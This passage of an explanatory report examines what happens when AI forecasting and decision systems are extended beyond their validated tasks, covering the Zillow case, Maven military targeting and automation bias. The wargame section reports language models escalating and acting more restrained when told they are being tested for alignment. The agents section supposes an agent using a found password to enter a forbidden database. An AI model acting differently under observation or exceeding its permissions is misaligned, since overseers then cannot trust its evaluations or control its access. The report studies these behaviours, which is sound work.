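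Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the penalty has a suitable mathematical shape and a small change in the model does not affect the outcomes too much. In the inflation example, squared error has a suitable shape, and the second condition means that b must be between −1 and 1. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle.

A stable model does not necessarily have the best score. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same calculation works for any yes-or-no event. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the published forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real probability by a fifth of a point.

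| Published probability | Real probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The 75% forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, but the overconfident 83% forecast gets the best score because it makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

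Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the stable model is close to the best-scoring one, so the difference may often be small. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for a stable point end up at the worst-scoring model.

One remedy is to retrain more cautiously. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a method that slows retraining and prevents large jumps between versions. In the inflation model, suppose each new forecast moves only halfway from the last forecast towards the latest outcome. With b = −1.2, the forecasts then go from 2 to 0.8 to 0.92 and settle near 0.91, instead of swinging ever more widely. With b = 1.2, they still grow without limit, but more slowly. Whether slower retraining is enough therefore depends on b, which the backtest didn't show.

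### The Lucas critique

Economists debated a closely related problem long before machine learning became common. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised the use of large statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. These models are fitted to data on how people behaved under past policies. But people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships the models describe.

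His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected, and that each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. For years inflation varies between 1% and 3%, and firms expect 2%. Output is 0.5% above trend when inflation is 3% and 0.5% below trend when it is 1%. An economist who fits a line to these data will conclude that 5% inflation would keep output 1.5% above trend. But when the government tries it, firms come to expect 5%, and output returns to trend while inflation stays at 5%.

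The errors can be large. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that governments introduce about every five years and withdraw after about a year. Firms would hurry to invest before it ended, and he calculated that its effect could be about 4.5 times as large as a standard estimate, which implicitly assumed that firms expected the credit to be permanent. He thought more realistic delays in investment would make the ratio somewhat smaller.

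Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts but argued that this success was no evidence that they could compare policies. Moving a model from forecasting next quarter's inflation to choosing an inflation policy is therefore a scope extension, even if the model, its data and the quantity it predicts stay the same. The argument applies equally to a neural network trained on past economic data. More data from the old policy would make its estimate of the old relationship more precise, but wouldn't show how people would behave under a new policy.

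### How policymakers allow for reactions

Policymakers already know this. Central banks usually base their forecasts on an explicit assumption about interest rates, and they publish them partly to influence what people expect. Economists also changed their models in response to Lucas. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early method that let people's expectations respond to a change of policy, and applies it to two models from the Federal Reserve system. Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of stable rules that the public understood, but he was much more pessimistic about forecasting the effects of unannounced, one-off decisions.

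This is good evidence that central banks don't ignore the problem, but it is weaker support for adding an AI forecast to their decisions. In a conventional policy model, staff can find the equation for people's reactions, argue about it and change it, although they may still get it wrong. A model trained only to match past outcomes has no such equation to inspect.

A successful central bank also makes its own data misleading. Suppose its staff forecast 4% inflation if interest rates stay the same, the bank raises rates, and inflation comes out at 2%. The forecast may have been right, but comparing it with the outcome gives an error of two percentage points. A model trained on many such episodes could learn to predict inflation near 2% whatever the warning signs. Its forecasts would be accurate as long as the bank kept reacting to those signs, but would fail if the bank relied on the forecasts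 and stopped reacting.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, shows what can go wrong when a company acts on an estimate. Its Zestimate is an algorithm's estimate of a home's current value. In its annual report for 2021, Zillow put the median error at 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. In 2018 the company started Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets. This removed a pricing expert from the process, according to the shareholders' complaint as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022).

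To buy a home, the company needs to predict what it will sell for after the renovation, perhaps months later, rather than what it is worth now. Making an offer also changes which errors matter. Suppose the estimates are 7% too high for half of all homes and 7% too low for the other half, so that they are right on average. If the company offers what it estimates and owners know what their homes are worth, they will accept only the high offers, and the company will overpay by 7% on every home it buys. Testing the estimates on all homes wouldn't reveal the overpayment.

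Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the book value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It said that home prices were far harder to forecast than it had anticipated, and that it also had too little capacity to renovate and resell homes. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

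The reason Zillow overpaid is disputed. According to court orders that Zillow (2026) submitted to the US Supreme Court, shareholders who sued the company alleged that it had fallen behind its competitors and launched "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. They alleged that managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's prices, while Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand explained the growth in purchases. They also said that Zillow cut contractors' pay, so many contractors turned down work and unrenovated homes piled up.

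No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud and said that the business "simply did not work out as the company had hoped", according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* that Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the case. If a judge approves the settlement, a court will probably never decide which explanation is correct.

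The size of the losses doesn't settle the question either. Zillow lost about $25,000 per home before interest, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022). The homes it sold in the third quarter of 2021 brought in about $387,000 on average, and the largest alleged price increase, 7%, comes to about $27,000 on a home at that price. That would have been enough to produce a typical loss without any error by the algorithm, but an algorithm that overestimated prices by 6% or 7% would have produced much the same loss. The Real Deal also reported that the losses were much smaller than Zillow had expected, so the company's forecasts may have become too pessimistic by the time it decided to close the business.

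Zillow's purchases made up about 0.6% of US home sales in that quarter, so they probably had little effect on national house prices. They may have affected prices in some of the cities where Zillow was most active. The case is therefore weak evidence that forecasts move markets, but better evidence that an estimate with a good record as a source of information may still be unsuitable for setting purchase prices.

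### When many firms use similar models

Zillow's chief executive told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). This matters more to a buyer of thousands of homes than to someone looking up one. If the errors on different homes are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, but a fall in the whole market makes many estimates too high at once. For n homes with a typical error of σ each and a correlation of ρ between any two errors,

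typical error of the average = σ √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Across 10,000 homes with a typical error of 7% each, the average error is 0.07% if the errors are unrelated and 3.5% if their correlation is 0.25. At $387,000 per home, the total error is about $3 million in the first case and $135 million in the second, although the accuracy figure for individual homes is 7% in both.

The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose ten lenders each use a model that has a 10% chance of badly overvaluing property in any year. If the models are unrelated, at least five of the lenders will make this mistake in about 0.16% of years. If all ten use the same model, they will all make it in 10% of years. In either case, an average of one lender a year makes the mistake, so a regulator who examined each lender separately would see no difference.

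Sharing a model can still be worthwhile if it is more accurate. If the shared model has only a 2% chance of the mistake, each lender fails one-fifth as often as before. But all ten now fail together in 2% of years, about twelve times as often as at least half of them did with separate models. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for ten lenders to fail at once than one at a time.

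Similar models can also strengthen the effect of forecasts on outcomes. Suppose twelve firms trade on forecasts of the same price, and each firm moves the price by 0.1 points for every point of its forecast. With one firm, b is 0.1, which is harmless. If all twelve use the same forecast, b is 1.2 and retraining makes the forecasts grow without limit. No firm would discover this by measuring only its own effect on the market. Buying models from different suppliers may not help much, because in this example twelve different models would all give the same forecast after retraining on the same outcome.

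The evidence on how similar real models are is mixed. The AI weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to fail together, and Eliseev and Seleznev's three language models all reacted to the 2008 date in the same direction. But NOAA's hybrid ensemble probably benefited from differences between AI and physical models. None of these studies measured how firms trade.

Shared errors are also different from *herding*, in which traders ignore their own information and copy one another. A language model that based its answers on a company's accounts rather than other traders' behavior might make herding less common. But if thousands of traders asked the same model about the same accounts, they could all buy at once without copying one another.

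## AI in military coordination

An enemy has a strong reason to make targeting software fail, whereas firms and households that react to an economic forecast usually aren't trying to make it wrong. Armed forces also have few reliable outcomes to check such software against. They are still adopting AI quickly, mostly to save time.

*Military coordination* means combining intelligence from many sources, proposing targets and courses of action, and assigning forces and supplies. The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that Palantir provides to the US armed forces, now does some of each.

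### From a satellite image to a strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir's documents and press reports to describe the system. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a road.

1. A computer-vision model, which Maven's developers trained to recognise objects in images, labels the launcher. A yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen.
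2. The analyst confirms or corrects the label.
3. The software puts the launcher on a map, together with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
4. A user selects the launcher as a target. An algorithm ranks the weapons that could hit it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user chooses an option and orders the strike.
6. Drones or satellites record the effect.

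The software judges what the object is and which weapon can best reach it, and the second judgement can be right when the first is wrong. If the vision model had mislabelled a fuel tanker, the algorithm would rank the weapons just as efficiently. The images from step 6 would show that the vehicle was destroyed, but perhaps not that it was the wrong vehicle.

Large language models let users question the system in plain English, according to CSIS. A former technology chief for Maven said the models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. These outputs are harder to check than a label identifying a truck, because there may be no single right answer.

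### How Maven grew

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The early software labelled objects in that footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to a book by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson cited by CSIS.

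Maven's uses have since spread well beyond targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that the Pentagon is adding data on logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations using a 90-day picture of the munitions stock.

Each of these steps is a scope extension. A model's ability to recognise trucks in a video does not show that it can forecast how many missiles a force will have left in three months. Stanley made a similar distinction in September 2026, saying in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that the department is very good at tactical uses but not at integrating its supply chains.

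The number of users has grown just as fast. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, told the same conference that Maven had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System, which runs on NATO servers with NATO data and supports models from Mistral AI and Meta, among others. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that it became fully operational on 22 June 2026, after it met the requirements of NATO's operational command and gained security accreditation. The system is now cleared for real missions, but security accreditation doesn't measure how often the system's recommendations are right.

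### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the US used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

It is unclear how much of this pace was due to the software. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy website, says the tempo was more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They may be using different baselines, but a doubling and a tenfold increase would support very different conclusions about Maven. The pace also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had chosen before the war.

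Accounts also differ on what the language model did. War on the Rocks says Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. CSIS describes language models in a more modest role, helping analysts query and interpret data. The officials Harper quotes credited Maven as a whole and did not say which targets, if any, a language model had proposed.

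The public figures come from sources with different interests and different access to the facts.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 users | Mazol, a named official |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley, a named official |
| Number of users doubles every six months | Palantir, the vendor |
| Language models make targeting five times faster | An unnamed intelligence official, in Manson's book |
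| About 20 staff matched a team of more than 2,000 | An outside assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 |
| A decision took three minutes instead of two or three hours | A named Army officer, about one exercise in 2026 |

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure the system's capacity, not how many targets US forces struck or how many of the targets were correct.

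### The case for using it

The best argument for Maven is that nobody would otherwise look at much of the data. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. A model that finds only some of the launchers in footage nobody would have watched is useful, even if a trained analyst would find more.

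AI also saves staff time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software does most of the gathering, analysts could spend the saved time on checking. But their commanders decide how that time is used, and may prefer to process more targets.

The comparison of 20 staff with more than 2,000 is impressive, but the larger team was working in the 2003 Iraq war and the smaller one in an exercise. The three-minute decision also comes from an exercise, in Morocco in May 2026. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) quotes the officer, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero, saying that the same decision "might have taken" two or three hours five years earlier. I think the saving is very likely real, because so many accounts agree on it, but its size is uncertain.

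A common picture can also prevent mistakes. Stanley said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Each transfer risked a copying error or an omission. If everyone sees the same map, a unit is also less likely to fire on friendly forces whose position another unit already knows.

Software might also correct human errors. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. One case doesn't establish that AI reduces errors overall. To show that, the Pentagon would need to compare how often strikes hit the wrong target with and without Maven, which the officials' claims about speed don't do.

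### What the accuracy figures cover

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, says Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. War on the Rocks described the comparison with analysts as the most recent public test data in 2026. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, which is plausible, but it gives no newer accuracy figure.

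These figures are for recognising objects, Maven's oldest task. They don't cover its weapon rankings, proposed courses of action or supply planning.

Even for object recognition, an analyst can't tell from a single percentage how many of the yellow boxes are correct. Suppose a model finds 60% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 4% of other vehicles as launchers. The table shows the results for two areas with 1,000 vehicles each.

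| | Launchers common | Launchers rare |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 500 | 50 |
| Launchers flagged | 300 | 30 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 20 | 38 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 44% |

The model is equally good in both areas, but most of its flags in the second are wrong because launchers are rare there. An operator who learned to trust it in the first area, where launchers are common, would be badly misled in the second.

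The model's stated confidence may not be a reliable guide to its accuracy. In 2021 a US Air Force general said that an experimental targeting model had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. If it reported 90% every time, its Brier score would be 0.61. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gave 50% would score 0.25. The general blamed the training data. That model was not Maven, but the case shows why confidence scores need to be tested separately in the conditions where people will rely on them.

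### Opponents who adapt

Hiding is the simplest way to defeat targeting software. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. This is one manufacturer's experience and not a controlled test, but he would benefit from claiming that the technology works better.

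An opponent can also choose when to move, so a model's average accuracy over past conditions is a poor guide to how well it will perform against that opponent. Suppose a vision model is right 73% of the time in good weather and 30% of the time in bad weather, and that 70% of the test images show good weather. Its overall accuracy on the test is about 60%, but if the opponent moves only in bad weather, its accuracy falls to 30%.

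If developers retrain the model on images of camouflaged vehicles, the enemy can change the camouflage or build decoys. Each round of retraining the economic model also changed the outcome again, but here the enemy is trying to make the model fail. A good record against Iran's fixed military sites would be weak evidence of how well the model would perform against mobile, hidden targets elsewhere.

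### Old data and short deadlines

AI systems that combine data faster can still rely on outdated data. A database may list a building as military years after its use has changed, as reportedly happened with a school in Minab, Iran. A vision model may not be able to correct the error, because the building may look the same from above.

The common picture makes this problem worse in one respect. When analysts consulted several disconnected systems, two of them might contain conflicting entries about a building, which could prompt someone to check. If every screen draws on the same record, an old entry looks like a fact everyone has agreed on.

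Checking also takes time. War on the Rocks reports that intelligence officials have set a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. If a 20-person team like the one in the Army exercises split these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That could be enough time to confirm a tank in an empty field, but it is not enough to find out who has been using a building this month.

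We can't tell from the Iran figures how long anyone spent reviewing a target. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people were working at once, and some may have reviewed the targets weeks earlier. We would need to know how long each review took to judge whether the tempo was too high.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers use simulations to test how language models would advise commanders in war. An early example was Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which models acted for invented nations. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between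 the United States and China.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more severe one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was accidental.

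At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two games the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 (a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other).

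GPT-5.2 also escalated much further in games with a deadline. Against the other models, it won six of the eight games with a deadline and lost all four without one. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. However, the deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios.

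The prompts probably caused some of the aggression. Payne told the models to play leaders with particular personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios presented an opportunity that might not come again. A model that escalates in this role may be playing the character well, so the 95% figure is a poor estimate of what a model would advise a real government. The change in GPT-5.2 is more informative because it shows that a model can look restrained in one set of tests and not in another.

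A model can also give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varying which country had to decide. They gave each model each prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts.

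This is far from random, since five random choices among five options would all agree less than 0.2% of the time. If a model gave its usual answer 84% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would agree on about 43% of prompts, and at least four would agree on about 83%. At least four actually agreed on only 67%. The models therefore seem to have had settled answers to some prompts and to have been nearly undecided on others. A staff officer who asks only once can't tell whether the model's answer is a settled one.

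The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons also varied by model, from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when the deciding country was North Korea. This might be a sensible reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training data. The benchmark has no correct answers, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

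Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", which reduced the average score from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's score fell.

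The sentence also changed how much each factor affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. The shift came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and domestic support, and the relative weight on civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. An evaluator who told the models the purpose of the test would get a reassuring result that might not hold when the models are used.

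Simulations can disprove a general claim, such as that a certain model always advises restraint, because one clear counterexample is enough. They can also show which changes in wording affect the answer. They can't show how often a model would give dangerous advice in a real headquarters, where the questions, data and consequences are different. They also test how models decide whether to start a war, which Maven's language models are not known to do. That task is very different from summarising a day's detections, so a model's performance on one is little evidence of its performance on the other.

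### Automation bias and human approval

The usual answer to these problems is to have a person make the final decision. In April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI would not make lethal battlefield decisions, although he didn't directly say whether that would always be so. In the Morocco drill, a person approved the target.

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person would notice and reject a bad recommendation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done.

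*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most of them then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

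People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. However, these rates include changes after both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance more than error. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

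Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. In rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

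The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret. For the cadets, it covers 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 easy rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) in which they should have received AI advice. It therefore appears to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, it greatly overstates algorithm aversion.

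The result on automation bias is encouraging, and it is some evidence that training helps. But cadets and civilians differ in many ways besides training, and the two surveys were three years apart. The task was also easier to resist than real targeting software in two respects:

- **Order.** The participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first, and may never form an independent view.
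- **Track record.** The participants had no long experience of the AI being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

If that review is right, improving a system can weaken the human check on it. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and a wary analyst catches 80% of the errors, leaving undetected errors in 2% of cases. An improved model is wrong in only 4% of cases, but the analyst trusts it more and catches only 25% of the errors, leaving undetected errors in 3% of cases. The improvement would still help if the analyst's vigilance fell less, so it matters how much people check in practice.

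Operators' accounts suggest that the concern is realistic. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, then came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the software had flagged each target. An unnamed soldier in Morocco told CBS News that he would never be comfortable delegating his decisions to a computer. Both accounts may be accurate, since a person can sincerely refuse to hand over decisions in principle and still approve nearly everything on a busy day.

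Organisations can create the same problem even when the operator has no bias. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Established practice was to use the automated settings by default, so the crews were partly doing what their organisation expected.

A human reviewer also needs information that the machine didn't have. If software is wrong about 5% of targets and a reviewer independently misses one error in five, 1% of the targets will still be wrong after review. If the errors come from an old database and the reviewer consults the same database, nearly all the errors will get through, however careful the reviewer is. More time would help only if the reviewer used it to check other sources, such as recent images or public records.

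Operators may accept most proposed targets because most are good, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that their review has failed. To test the review, a commander could mix some targets known to be wrong into an exercise and count how many the operators reject.

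## Extending a system beyond its validated task

Maven started by labelling objects in drone video, and the Pentagon now wants it to help plan munitions supplies. Such extensions are common, and many are reasonable. For example, ECMWF extended its AI system to ocean waves and snow cover and checked the results against its physical model. A rule against all extensions would have prevented that work. Identifying exactly what changes is more useful, because a test result may still hold after some changes but not others.

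### Four kinds of extension

Each kind of scope extension leaves a different question open.

| What changes | Example | What the old test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A weather model forecasts heat beyond any in its training data | Whether its errors grow in unfamiliar weather |
| Predicted quantity | A model trained on wind and temperature forecasts ocean waves | How accurate it is on waves |
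| Use | A company buys homes at an estimated price that it used to publish only as information | Which errors now cost money, and how sellers react |
| Authority | Software that used to recommend closing a flood barrier now closes it | How many errors the operator used to catch |

Letting a system act without human approval can lead to more mistakes even if its accuracy stays the same, because its past results may depend on people catching its errors. The change can look like a simple gain in efficiency because the system still does the same job. Suppose a port's software wrongly recommends closing the flood barrier 20 times over several years, and the operator stops 15 of these closures. The port's records show five mistaken closures. If the software then acts alone with the same accuracy, the port should expect 20 over the next period of the same length.

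Some extensions make several changes at once, as when Zillow turned a published estimate into a purchase offer and removed a pricing expert from the process. If such an extension fails, it may be hard to tell which change was responsible.

### Dual use and unauthorised actions

Scope extension is easy to confuse with *dual use*, which means that a technology serves both civilian and military purposes. A wind forecast that helps an airline land its planes can also help an air force land its planes. If the airfields, seasons and lead times are similar, the airline's test results should hold for the air force too. More testing of the forecast wouldn't answer objections to what the air force does with its planes. Adapting a weather model to forecast air pollution, however, is a large extension even if its only uses are civilian.

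The other problem arises with *agents*, general-purpose models that can take actions such as running programs. For example, an agent asked for an inflation forecast might find a password in a file and use it to open a database it has no permission to use. The agent exceeds its permissions on its own, whereas in a scope extension people decide to give a system a new job or more power. The two problems also need different safeguards, because better access controls could keep the agent out of the database but wouldn't make its forecast more accurate. Nor would a long record of accurate forecasts be a reason to expect the agent to stay within its permissions.

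### What can move from weather to war

A specialised weather model such as AIFS can't plan a battle, because it works only with numbers that describe the weather. It has no inputs for bridges, fuel shortages or enemy brigades, and it can't output orders. A weather model's success can therefore affect military planning only indirectly.

A general-purpose model can be used in both domains because it accepts text on any subject. It uses the same parameters to answer questions about hurricanes and supply lines, so some of what it learned for one might help with the other.

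A software platform like Maven, which displays data and passes tasks between users, can also be extended from targeting to logistics. But it may use different models for each job, and a reliable map display is not evidence that a forecast shown on it is right.

Trust in one AI system can carry over to another, even if the two have only the term "AI" in common. For example, a minister who has seen AI forecast a hurricane well may be more willing to buy an AI system for military planning. Distrust can spread in the same way, as in Klement's argument from inflation forecasts to the battlefield.

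### The argument for extension

A careful supporter of extending a system from task A to task B could argue as follows:

1. The system does well at A.
2. Doing well at A shows that it has a certain competence.
3. B requires that competence.
4. The conditions and the costs of errors in B are close enough to those in A.

The system will therefore probably do well enough at B.

It is sensible to judge whether a system can do a new task by how well it does others, and employers do much the same when they hire someone for an unfamiliar job. But employers know from long experience which human skills go together, and AI systems can have quite different combinations. GPT-4o could give decades of US unemployment figures almost exactly. That would suggest years of studying the economy if a person did it, but it was mostly evidence that GPT-4o had memorized the figures.

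Doubts about the premises also add up. Someone who is certain that the system does well at A, and 90% sure of each of the three later premises given the ones before it, should be only about 73% sure that they all hold. If any of them fails, the system might still do well at B for some other reason, but its record at A would not be evidence of that.

### General capability

The broadest argument for transfer is that AI models seem to have something like general ability. Language models that score well on mathematics tests also tend to score well on tests of programming and reading comprehension. Developers don't train a separate model for each subject, and a new model usually improves on many subjects at once. If abilities are correlated in this way, a model's record on tasks with tests should be some evidence of its ability on a task that has no test.

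A model's score on one test gives some indication of its score on another, but less than a strong correlation suggests. If the correlation between models' scores on the two tests is r, knowing a model's score on one reduces the typical error in predicting its score on the other to √(1 − r²) of what it would otherwise be. Even a high correlation of 0.8 leaves 60% of the original error.

A correlation also only compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that any of them is good enough. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on weather questions and 10%, 15% and 20% on supply-planning questions. The correlation is perfect, and the weather test correctly identifies the best planner, but that model still scores only 20% on planning.

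Researchers can calculate these correlations only for tasks that have a score. Many high-stakes tasks, such as allocating forces in a war, have no agreed score. Applying the correlations to such tasks assumes that they resemble the tasks researchers can score, which is what a supporter of the extension needs to show.

### Aurora's move from weather to air quality and waves

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from Aurora, an AI model developed at Microsoft. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) describe training it on more than a million hours of mostly atmospheric data, then fine-tuning it for several tasks, three of which are shown below.

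| Task | Data for fine-tuning | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, up to 5 days ahead | Pollution analyses from October 2017 to May 2022, and a lower-quality reanalysis from 2003 to 2021 | May to November 2022 | As good as or better than Europe's physical air-quality model (CAMS) on 74% of targets |
| Ocean waves, up to 10 days ahead | Wave and weather data from 2016 to 2021 | 2022 | As good as or better than ECMWF's physical wave model on 86% of targets |
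| Tropical cyclone tracks, up to 5 days ahead | ECMWF's high-resolution weather data | Cyclones of 2022 and 2023 | Smaller errors than the official forecasts of every agency compared |

The researchers also trained a model from scratch on the pollution data. The fine-tuned Aurora outperformed it on every target, by 54% on average. This is strong evidence that what Aurora had learned about the atmosphere helped it forecast pollution. Winds carry pollutants and raise waves, so the new tasks required some of what Aurora had already learned.

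However, the 54% figure comes from comparing two models that both trained on pollution data. It shows that learning about weather first helped Aurora, but not that a weather model could forecast pollution without further training. For waves, the researchers also had to change the model itself so that it could handle the lack of wave data over land and sea ice.

The separate tests also revealed weaknesses that Aurora's weather record couldn't have shown. CAMS was better than Aurora at forecasting ozone in the very upper atmosphere. It was also better at forecasting all the gases in the lower atmosphere 12 hours ahead, which matters to anyone deciding whether to exercise outdoors that evening. The pollution test covered only about half a year and compared the forecasts with CAMS's own estimates of pollution, not with independent measurements.

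Aurora's results are therefore a good reason to try a successful model on a related task, since adapting it may take few resources and work well. But Bodnar and colleagues tested Aurora separately on every new task, so their results give much weaker support for using a model on a new task without testing it there.

### A good score on the wrong measure

Aurora's record on *atmospheric rivers* shows how a model can do well on a standard score but badly on what a user needs. An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of very moist air that can bring heavy rain when it reaches land. A water agency in California might want to know whether one will arrive next week, and the model with the most accurate moisture forecast may not be the best at predicting this.

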